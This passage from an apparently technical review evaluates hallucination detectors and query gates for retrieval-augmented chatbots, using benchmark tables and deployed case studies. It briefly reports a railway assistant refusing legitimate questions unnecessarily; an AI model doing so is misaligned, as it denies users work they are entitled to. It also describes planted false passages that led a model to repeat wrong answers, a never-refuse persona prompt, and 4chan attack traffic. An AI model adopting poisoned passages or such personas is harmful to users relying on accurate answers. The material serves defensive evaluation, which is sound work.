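- The other three are a logistic regression, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a classifier on sparse-autoencoder features.

RAGTruth covers three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured JSON data. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-2-7B. The last column shows how each detector performed on SQuAD after the researchers tuned or trained it on RAGTruth.

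| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.682 | 0.523 | 0.641 | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.711 | 0.485 |

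Four of the five detectors do better on RAGTruth as a whole than on any of its three tasks. This is possible because the business descriptions contain far more unsupported answers than the other tasks do. A detector that gives every description a high score will rank the unsupported ones above supported summaries and answers to questions, which improves its overall result even if it can't distinguish supported descriptions from unsupported ones.

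To measure the effect, Dubanowska and colleagues built a naive classifier that flags every business description and passes everything else. The published precision and recall figures fit a test set with 150 answers per task, of which 123 descriptions, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries are unsupported. The naive rule then catches 123 of 226 unsupported answers and wrongly flags 27 of 224 supported ones, so its AUROC is

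(1 + 123/226 − 27/224) / 2 = 0.712.

ReDeEP's published results on the same data are 0.733 and 0.746 for its two variants. A rule that doesn't use the answer can perform nearly as well. The models' hidden states also contain the cue, since a linear probe on them identified the JSON task perfectly. Tests by Oblovatny and colleagues provide some independent confirmation. When they tested the tasks separately with Mistral, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.54 on RAGTruth's questions and 0.47 on its summaries.

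Transfer fails even between RAGTruth's own tasks. When the researchers trained the four detectors other than ReDeEP on one task and tested them on another, the AUROCs ranged from 0.446 to 0.653, and most were within a few points of 0.5. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth also gave results close to chance.

ReDeEP shows that methods without a trained classifier can have the same problem. Developers must tune its settings. With Llama-3-8B, its AUROC on Dolly, a third data set, was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly but 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, using settings tuned on Dolly lowered its AUROC only from 0.754 to 0.723. This smaller drop may not mean that the settings transfer well, because differences between RAGTruth's tasks could still be raising the AUROC.

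The failure on SQuAD may come partly from a difference in labelling. People labelled the RAGTruth responses by checking them against the supplied text. For SQuAD, Dubanowska and colleagues had each model answer the questions, then had Llama-3-70B compare the answers with human reference answers. The SQuAD labels therefore measure correctness rather than support, so a detector that correctly flagged unsupported answers would still lose some accuracy. Labelling can't fully explain the failure, because transfer also failed between the RAGTruth tasks, which share one labelling scheme.

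The study recommends that researchers begin with a precise definition of the fault they want to detect. It then gives five guidelines:

1. Compare the detector with naive rules based on features of the training data, such as the task.
2. Compare it with simple linear probes.
3. Train or tune on one data set and test on another, even if the method is nominally unsupervised.
4. Check that the signal behaves logically, for example when a sentence is negated.
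5. Try to highlight the incorrect part of the answer.

Dubanowska and colleagues also suggest narrower targets than "hallucination", such as whether the model knows a given entity, or when it switches from the supplied text to its own knowledge. They don't claim transfer is impossible, and the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. Still, their results resemble those of Chen, Kur and colleagues, who found that the performance of hidden-state detectors of harmful text collapsed on new sources of harmless text.

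### Better transfer with token probabilities

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) reports better transfer for a detector called LeMUQ. It checks answers to questions about images, such as where the bird in a photograph usually lives. The answering model receives the question, the image and one retrieved section of a Wikipedia article. LeMUQ then records the probability of each answer token under four conditions: with the full input, without the image, without the retrieved text, and without either. RoBERTa, a small language model, computes a score from the question, the retrieved text, the answer and these probabilities.

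Removing the retrieved text shows how much the answer depended on it. If a token has a probability of 0.9 with the text and 0.2 without it, the text probably supplied that part of the answer. If the probability is 0.9 either way, the model may have relied on the image or its own knowledge. LeMUQ learns how to interpret these differences from labelled answers.

| Change between training and test | LeMUQ AUROC |
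|---|---|
| None | 0.833–0.923 |
| Different retriever | 0.791–0.913 |
| Different data set | 0.646–0.852 |
| LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen3-VL | 0.801–0.852 |
| Qwen3-VL to LLaVA-1.5 | 0.669–0.718 |

Changing the retriever made little difference, and even the worst result in the table is well above chance. But predictive entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how uncertain the model is, had an average AUROC of 0.752 without labelled training data. Over the same 12 test conditions, LeMUQ averaged 0.880 when the training data matched and about 0.77 after a change of data set, so the change removed most of its advantage. After the move from Qwen3-VL to LLaVA, LeMUQ did worse than predictive entropy in all six tests.

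Several differences could explain the contrast with the results of Dubanowska and colleagues. LeMUQ's two data sets both contain factual questions about images, share one Wikipedia knowledge base and define a correct answer in the same way. Moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD, by contrast, changes the style of the answers, the meaning of the labels and the mix of tasks. LeMUQ also had much more training data, with 15,000 questions per data set and up to five answers to each.

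The type of input probably also matters. A probability of 0.9 means roughly the same thing on any data set, whereas a direction in a model's hidden states may separate the classes on one data set and mean something else on another. Training LeMUQ on RAGTruth and testing it on SQuAD, without the image conditions, would help distinguish between these explanations.

Binz and colleagues label an answer as good if it exactly matches the reference answer, so LeMUQ doesn't directly detect unsupported answers. Only 10–17% of the answers were correct, partly because the retriever often missed the right document. A query gate might have caught some of those questions before the model answered. Errors may be subtler and harder to detect in a system that is usually right.

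### One wrong number

Suppose a passage gives the interval between the first and second vaccine doses as 21 days, but the chatbot's answer gives it as 12. The answer is on topic, fluent and almost identical to a supported one, so its embedding may differ very little from that of the supported answer.

Suppose an encoder embeds a 20-token answer by averaging one vector of length 1 per token. If the vectors for "21" and "12" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, they are √(2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63 apart, so swapping one for the other moves the average by 0.63/20, or about 0.03. If a harmless rewording instead replaces five other tokens with words whose vectors have a similarity of 0.3 to the originals, each vector moves by about 1.18. If those vectors move in unrelated directions, the average moves by √5 × 1.18/20 ≈ 0.13. The harmless change moves the embedding about four times as far as the dangerous one.

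The prompt-distance score has a similar weakness. If one answer token changes and all other vectors stay fixed, then

change in MMD² = (2/n) × (a − b),

where n is the number of answer tokens, a is the change in that token's mean similarity to the other answer tokens, and b is the change in its mean similarity to the prompt tokens. Say the prompt has 300 tokens, including a single "21". The swap lowers the similarity to that token from 0.9 to 0.5 and leaves the other similarities alone. Then a = 0, b = −0.4/300, and MMD² rises by about 0.00013 on a scale that can reach 2. If the wrong number instead became less similar to everything, a and b would both fall and largely cancel out.

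NCI and fDBD average token scores over the whole response, which dilutes a single error in the same way. Faults that change the entire answer are easier to detect, as Sinha found with swapped answers.

The calculation may underestimate how well hidden states reveal unsupported answers, because it keeps the other vectors fixed. In a real model, the vector at "12" depends on everything before it, including the passage, and later vectors depend on "12". An attention head that reads the number from the passage might respond strongly to the mismatch.

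On one data set used by Aiersilan, linear probes separated true statements from false ones with AUROCs of 0.998–1.000, even though the paired statements share a prompt and differ in a single important word, such as Paris or Berlin as the capital of France. But this is an easy version of the problem. The probe reads the last token of the answer, which is usually the swapped word or part of it, so the error isn't averaged with other tokens. There is no passage to check, and the models probably know the facts already. The set also has only 78 facts, with two statements for each, so a sample of 400 has to repeat facts, and many test facts probably appeared in training.

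Dubanowska and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Levinstein and Herrmann in which negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to that of random guessing. The detector seemed to have learned something like "true and contains no negation". Errors involving negation can be serious in RAG, for example when a passage says that a vaccine is not suitable for a certain group and the answer omits the "not".

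Dedicated support checkers can avoid the averaging by judging parts of an answer separately. Dubanowska and colleagues point to LettuceDetect (2025), which uses a separate text model to mark the unsupported words. Such a checker can flag "12 days" even if it accepts the other 18 or so tokens. Researchers can use RAGTruth to test whether a checker marks the right words, because its human labels mark exactly which words are unsupported. When Dubanowska and colleagues published their study, they knew of no detector based purely on a model's internal states that had been evaluated this way.

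Support checkers also need tests on natural errors, because the fine-tuned detector studied by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues did much worse on errors that had not been created deliberately. It would also be useful to change one number or remove one "not" in supported answers and measure how often the detector scores the edited version as worse. The same test should include harmless rewordings of each answer, since a score that rises for those as well is responding to any change in the text.

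## Evidence from query gates, live traffic and deployed systems

Query gates reject questions far from the knowledge base, on the assumption that the answers would be bad, whereas support checkers need a finished answer. In tests, gates detect questions on unrelated topics well. They do much worse on hostile questions from real users and on questions that fit the topic but have no answer in the documents.

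### A gate built from the knowledge base

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues presented their gate at the ACL conference in July 2026, with tests on vaccines, substance use and 14 other subjects. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each document in the knowledge base into a vector of 768 numbers. Principal component analysis then finds the 200 directions in which these vectors vary most.
2. The developer keeps a small number of the 200. One method keeps the directions with the most variance. The other runs a t-test on each direction, comparing in-domain with out-of-domain training questions, and keeps the directions with the lowest p-values.
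3. The gate projects a new question onto the chosen directions.
4. One of six rules accepts or rejects the question.

The three geometric rules draw a ball, a cube or a box around the new question and take a majority vote among the training questions inside. If the shape is empty, they reject the question. The other three rules are logistic regression, a two-class SVM and a Gaussian mixture. All six learn from out-of-domain questions as well as in-domain ones, so none is a one-class detector.

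The t-test can identify a direction in which the documents vary little but the two kinds of question differ. For the ball rule on vaccine questions, only 4 of the 15 directions the t-test selected were among the 15 with the most variance. But the selection depends on the out-of-domain examples available, so a direction that separates vaccine questions from chess questions may not separate them from attacks.

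The ordinary tests mixed each subject's questions with an equal number from the other subjects. Averaged over the 16 subjects, the rules were right 82–95% of the time. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then tested two kinds of attack on the vaccine chatbot. For the first, GPT-4o wrote 560 short hostile questions and statements. The second used real ones that users connected with the forum 4chan had sent to a deployed vaccine chatbot on a single day. The researchers labelled 201 of these by hand, according to whether the knowledge base could answer them.

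The table gives accuracies for three of the rules, using directions chosen by t-test, and for three standard methods. For the attack tests, the gates used model-written attacks as out-of-domain training examples.

| Gate | Vaccines, ordinary | Vaccines, model-written attacks | Vaccines, 4chan sample | Substance use, ordinary | Substance use, model-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.985 | 0.937 | 0.761 | 0.944 | 0.870 |
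| SVM | 0.976 | 0.893 | 0.607 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.942 | 0.791 | 0.512 | 0.960 | 0.875 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.990 | 0.944 | 0.761 | 0.800 | 0.662 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.976 | 0.771 |
| ODIN (adjusted classifier confidence) | 0.966 | 0.849 | 0.353 | 0.976 | 0.906 |

Every gate does worse on the 4chan sample than on ordinary questions, and even these accuracies probably overstate how well the gates work. Two geometric rules not shown here rejected more than 99% of the full 4chan set, and both had an accuracy of 0.766 on the hand-labelled sample. The accuracy of a rule that rejects nearly everything is close to the share of questions that should be rejected, so roughly 154 of the 201 questions in the sample were probably out-of-domain. The best gate had an accuracy of 0.771 on this sample, which amounts to classifying only one more question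 correctly than those two rules.

The labels for the model-written attacks are also questionable. GPT-4o was instructed to write questions the chatbot should not answer, and everything it wrote was labeled out-of-domain. One example was "Do COVID vaccines install microchips?", but a chatbot meant to address doubts about vaccines may well have a good answer to that question.

### Near-perfect scores on tests with only attacks

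The paper's appendix reports accuracies of 0.99 or 1.0 on attacks for some geometric rules. These test sets count every question as out-of-domain, so a gate that rejects everything would get a perfect score. The appendix also gives the share of test questions that had at least one training question inside the shape, which shows how many the rule rejected automatically.

| Rule and choice of directions | Out-of-domain training examples | Attack-only test | Accuracy on attacks | Attacks with a neighbour | Accuracy on mixed test | Mixed questions with a neighbour |
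|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, t-test | Model-written attacks | 4chan | 0.996 | 0.4% | 0.937 | 43.7% |
| Cube, variance | Model-written attacks | 4chan | 0.996 | 0.7% | 0.937 | 44.2% |
| Ball, variance | 4chan | Model-written | 1.000 | 0.2% | 0.922 | 45.6% |
| Box, variance | 4chan | Model-written | 1.000 | 0.7% | 0.922 | 46.1% |
| Ball, t-test | Other subjects | 4chan | 0.643 | 91.6% | 0.985 | 99.0% |

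The first four rules rejected almost every attack because its shape contained no neighbours. The attack-only tests can't distinguish these rules from a gate that rejects every question, but the mixed tests can, because about half of their questions are genuine vaccine questions. In the mixed tests, the rules found neighbours for 44–46% of all questions and were right more than 92% of the time, so they must have accepted most of the genuine ones.

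But all four rules use a radius of only 0.01 in four or five dimensions. Suppose there are 500 training questions, spread independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. Even at the densest point in four dimensions, there would be only about a 2% chance that any training question was within 0.01 of a new question in every coordinate. Most of the genuine test questions did have a training question that close, so they were probably repeats or close copies, which are common in chatbot logs. Rules this strict accept questions with familiar wording and reject nearly all others.

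A later test supports this reading, although the settings may have differed. GPT-4o reworded 150 vaccine questions so that they shared as few words as possible with the originals. The three geometric rules accepted only 50 to 73 of them, so they would often have rejected unusually worded questions about side effects from real users.

If the hand-labelled sample is representative, the knowledge base could answer nearly a quarter of the questions in the 4chan set, so an ideal gate would score about 0.77 on it rather than near 1.0.

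The last row of the table is the fairest test of unfamiliar attacks, because that gate was trained only on questions about other subjects. It classified 98.5% of ordinary questions correctly but rejected only 64.3% of the 4chan questions and 53.3% of the model-written attacks. With a newer encoder, logistic regression classified every ordinary question correctly but still rejected only 63% of the model-written attacks.

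### Do rejected questions get bad answers?

The end-to-end test combined the 150 reworded vaccine questions with 150 from 4chan. The Gaussian mixture had the highest overall accuracy of the six rules. It accepted 134 of the vaccine questions but rejected only 48 of the 4chan ones. GPT-4o, prompted to act as the gate, accepted 126 of the vaccine questions and rejected 89 of the 4chan ones. The mixture took about 26 microseconds per question once the embedding was available, and GPT-4o took 3.2 seconds.

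By these figures, the mixture rejects 32% of hostile questions and 10.7% of genuine ones. If 1% of traffic is hostile, about 3% of the mixture's rejections are correct. That share rises to 75% if half of the questions are hostile, as they might be during an attack like the one from 4chan. Hostile traffic arrives in bursts, so a gate tuned on a quiet week can behave very differently during an attack.

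Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested whether out-of-domain questions led to worse answers by having a language model answer every question without a gate. People and a GPT-4o judge then rated the answers' relevance and correctness from 1 to 5. Each pair in the table gives the mean rating for in-domain questions, then the mean for out-of-domain ones.

| Subject and answering model | Relevance | Correctness |
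|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, GPT-4o (rated by people) | 4.71 and 4.37 | 4.43 and 4.38 |
| Vaccines, Llama | 4.25 and 3.71 | 4.46 and 4.44 |
| Vaccines, OLMo 2 13B | 4.39 and 3.69 | 4.66 and 4.59 |
| Substance use, GPT-3.5 (rated by people) | 3.03 and 2.31 | 4.33 and 4.09 |
| Substance use, GPT-4o (rated by GPT-4o) | 4.73 and 4.41 | 4.84 and 4.41 |

Relevance fell out-of-domain in every case. Correctness barely changed on vaccines but dropped clearly for GPT-4o's answers on substance use. The vaccine result depends partly on 18 answers that the main analysis left out because the researchers considered them impossible to assess scientifically. With those included, the GPT-4o judge's mean correctness score for GPT-4o's vaccine answers fell from 4.75 in-domain to 4.47 out-of-domain, although human ratings still showed no significant difference.

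The gate's decisions did track relevance. Among the 4chan questions, the judge's mean relevance score was 3.54 for answers the mixture would have blocked and 4.41 for those it would have let through. The researchers take this as a sign that the gate's misses are fairly harmless. But many of the misses may not have been errors, because the knowledge base could answer some 4chan questions and the researchers apparently didn't label these 150 individually.

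An out-of-distribution question is therefore a reasonable warning that the answer may not address the question. It is much weaker evidence that the answer is false, and the study didn't measure whether answers were unsafe. The correctness prompt told GPT-4o to apply medical standards and ignore ethical ones, so accurate instructions for something dangerous could score 5. No one rated whether the retrieved passages supported the answers, so some correct answers may have been unsupported.

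The researchers also told GPT-4o, the answering model, to play a character who never refuses, because they wanted as many answers as possible. It answered 281 of the 300 questions, and a second prompt with a similar aim produced 16 more answers. In a normal deployment, the model would refuse some of the hostile questions itself, so the gate would prevent fewer bad answers than this test implies.

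Policy is a separate axis from the one this gate tests, so even a perfect gate would pass the lawyer's custody question.

### On topic but unanswerable

The goodness-of-fit tests in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) were an earlier step towards these gates. Their null hypothesis is that a new question comes from the same distribution as questions the documents can answer. The simplest test computes a p-value, much as conformal methods do, from the similarity between the question and its nearest document, and rejects the question if the p-value is 5% or less. Developers without a set of answerable questions can have a language model write some from the documents, but the 5% limit on false rejections is then no longer guaranteed.

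With medical textbooks as the knowledge base, most versions had AUROCs above 0.99 on general-knowledge questions and 0.85–0.97 on other medical questions. With abstracts from the PubMed research database, AUROC on the BioASQ biomedical questions fell to 0.58–0.66. Part of that drop may come from the labels, because questions from a different data set counted as unanswerable even though PubMed abstracts could probably answer many BioASQ questions.

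On the textbook task, similarity-based tests beat two standard out-of-distribution scores, Mahalanobis distance and a one-class SVM, on every data set. The gap was largest for general-knowledge questions, where Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.72–0.80 and the SVM 0.76–0.83. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the density methods had too few examples for the number of dimensions. Better retrieval didn't guarantee better detection, since the encoder that led to the most accurate answers on medical exam questions was the worst at spotting questions outside the knowledge base.

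Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested near misses more directly in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*. They ran a complete RAG system offline on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. The knowledge base held 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. The 300 questions were of three kinds: answerable from a passage, on the same topics but written to be unanswerable, or about seven articles left out of the knowledge base. The gate rejected a question if its highest cosine similarity to any passage was below a threshold. A conformal procedure set this threshold to keep at least 90% of answerable questions on average.

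| Kind of question | Mean best similarity | Standard deviation | Rejected by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 0.60 | 0.07 | 9% |
| On topic, unanswerable | 0.56 | 0.08 | 28% |
| Outside the knowledge base | 0.44 | 0.05 | 88% |

The score separated answerable questions from those outside the knowledge base with an AUROC of 0.97, but the AUROC was only 0.68 for separating them from on-topic unanswerable questions. The second figure is lower because the score measures similarity, and a question about when a treaty expired will lie close to a passage about when it was signed, even if the passage doesn't mention an expiry date.

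Suppose that of 1,000 live questions, 800 are answerable, 150 are on topic but unanswerable, and 50 are off topic. At the measured rates, the gate rejects 72 of the answerable questions, 42 of the on-topic unanswerable ones, and 44 of the off-topic ones. Nearly half of the rejected questions are answerable, and 108 of the on-topic unanswerable ones still get through.

The answering models were better than the gate at catching on-topic unanswerable questions. Their prompt included an instruction to say when the passages didn't contain an answer, and the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, declined 71% of these questions. Counting replies that contained a citation but no answer as refusals raised this to 77%. Adding the gate raised it to 84%, but also lowered the share of correct answers by 7 percentage points. The gate worked best on questions outside the knowledge base, but all three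 models already declined 91–99% of those, so it could add little.

High similarity also does not protect against false documents. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis took 30 questions that their 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly and added 150 short passages that repeated the questions with wrong answers. These passages matched the questions so closely that the mean similarity between a question and its best match rose to 0.80, far above the threshold of 0.50. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and answered none correctly.

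The study used only one data set, and its AUROC of 0.97 depends on which seven articles the researchers left out. They didn't check whether other passages could answer the "unanswerable" questions. The threshold also varied with the calibration sample, which contained about 50 answerable questions. In the worst 2.5% of random splits, the gate kept 77% or fewer of the remaining answerable questions. Both authors work for a company that sells software in this area, though they have released their code and data.

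### Fixed thresholds in a railway system

Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, describe a system in practical use. It answers engineers' questions about three European specifications for train control, one of them 701 pages long. Early testers asked for protection against off-topic questions and misuse, so the developers added two checks:

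- The first averages the cosine similarity between the question and the retrieved passages, and rejects the question if the average is below 0.3.
- The second does the same for the finished answer, with a threshold of 0.5.

The system has both a query gate and an answer check. The developers chose the two thresholds after a period of testing and say the thresholds are strict enough to exclude most undesirable behaviour, but they report no error rate for either check. Five testers rated each version and noticed that the first sometimes showed the standard refusal unnecessarily. They found this improved in the second version, which had a new retriever and prompt, but the paper doesn't report how many needless refusals either version gave or how many bad answers passed.

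Testers gave the lowest rating to 15% of the third version's responses. This percentage doesn't measure the guardrail's error rate, because a low rating could mean that the checks missed a bad answer or blocked a good one.

Averaging over passages can reject a well-supported answer, because the system usually retrieves three passages and the answer may need only one. If an answer's similarities to its passages are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.47, and the check rejects the answer even though the first passage fully supports it. But an answer that combines the wording of all three passages and gets a braking distance wrong would pass easily.

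The values 0.3 and 0.5 are also specific to this system. In the Raspberry Pi study, questions outside the knowledge base had a mean best similarity of 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a threshold of 0.3 would have let almost all of them through. That study used a different encoder and took the similarity of the best passage instead of the average. Developers who copy a threshold from another project usually don't realize that it depends on these choices.

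*The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) notes that developers using LangChain, the software library behind the railway system, often filter documents with such a fixed similarity threshold. On questions that need reasoning, the highest similarity predicted successful retrieval with an AUROC of only 0.583, while a score based on the gap between similarities reached 0.724.

A case study in *Your Retriever Already Knows* (2026) found a larger difference between a baseline similarity score and a trained detector. It used 302 test questions for SÚJB, the Czech nuclear safety authority, of which 202 were answerable. The baseline separated answerable from unanswerable questions no better than guessing (AUROC 0.489). The detector, which used the shape of the whole list of similarities, reached 0.934 because unanswerable questions produced unusually flat lists. Among the answerable questions, however, the trained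 methods predicted whether retrieval would succeed with AUROCs of only 0.753–0.771. The unanswerable questions were adversarial, so ordinary users' questions that fall just outside the documents may be harder to detect.

These results suggest that developers should try the pattern of similarities before paying for a larger model, since the retriever already computes the similarities. They don't show that one pattern works everywhere. In the Raspberry Pi study, the highest similarity alone was enough to detect foreign topics.

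### Error rates in live use

Measured error rates from deployed systems are rare, but *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) reports some for a clinical system. The paper's model predicts which questions will lead to a rejected answer. At a strict threshold, meant for withholding answers, 88% of its flags were correct, with three false alarms in the whole test set, which implies about 25 flags in total. At looser thresholds, meant for adding a warning, it caught 94–99% of the rejected answers but raised more false alarms.

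A clinic can use this result because it includes the share of correct flags under conditions close to deployment and gives separate thresholds for two actions with different consequences. But a rejected answer may just be unhelpful, so the figures don't measure unsafe answers. There were only three false alarms, so the 88% figure could change noticeably in another month.

The main obstacle to more such figures is labelling. *Re:CAP* (2026) describes audits of two live RAG systems with 400 queries in total. The audits could look for gaps in retrieval but couldn't measure recall (the share of relevant material found), because nobody had listed the relevant documents for each query.

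Query gates are harder to evaluate because a blocked question produces no answer, so nobody can check whether the answer would have been bad. A developer can first run the gate without letting it block anything, then have people rate a random sample of answers to both flagged and unflagged questions. The sample has to be large. If 1% of answers are bad, 1,000 random answers contain about ten bad ones, and a gate that flags nine of those ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

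Detecting a change in traffic takes much less work. Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested batches, comparing the similarity scores of 50 new questions with those of 50 known answerable ones. With the textbooks as the knowledge base, the test always flagged a batch when 30% of its questions were common-sense ones. Medical questions from another exam had to make up at least 60% of the batch. A developer could run this test daily without labels, but it would show only that the questions had changed, and it might miss a gradual move into neighbouring topics for a long time.

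Live systems can also fail in ways that no test of a score would reveal. *RAGAL* reports that the prompts in its government support assistant were often too long for the configured limit, and that the software silently cut off the beginning. This removed the highest-ranked documents and about 2,000 tokens of rules, including every guard the developers had written. All earlier end-to-end scores came from the system in this state. Sending a few fixed questions through the live system each day, including some it should refuse, might have exposed the fault much sooner.
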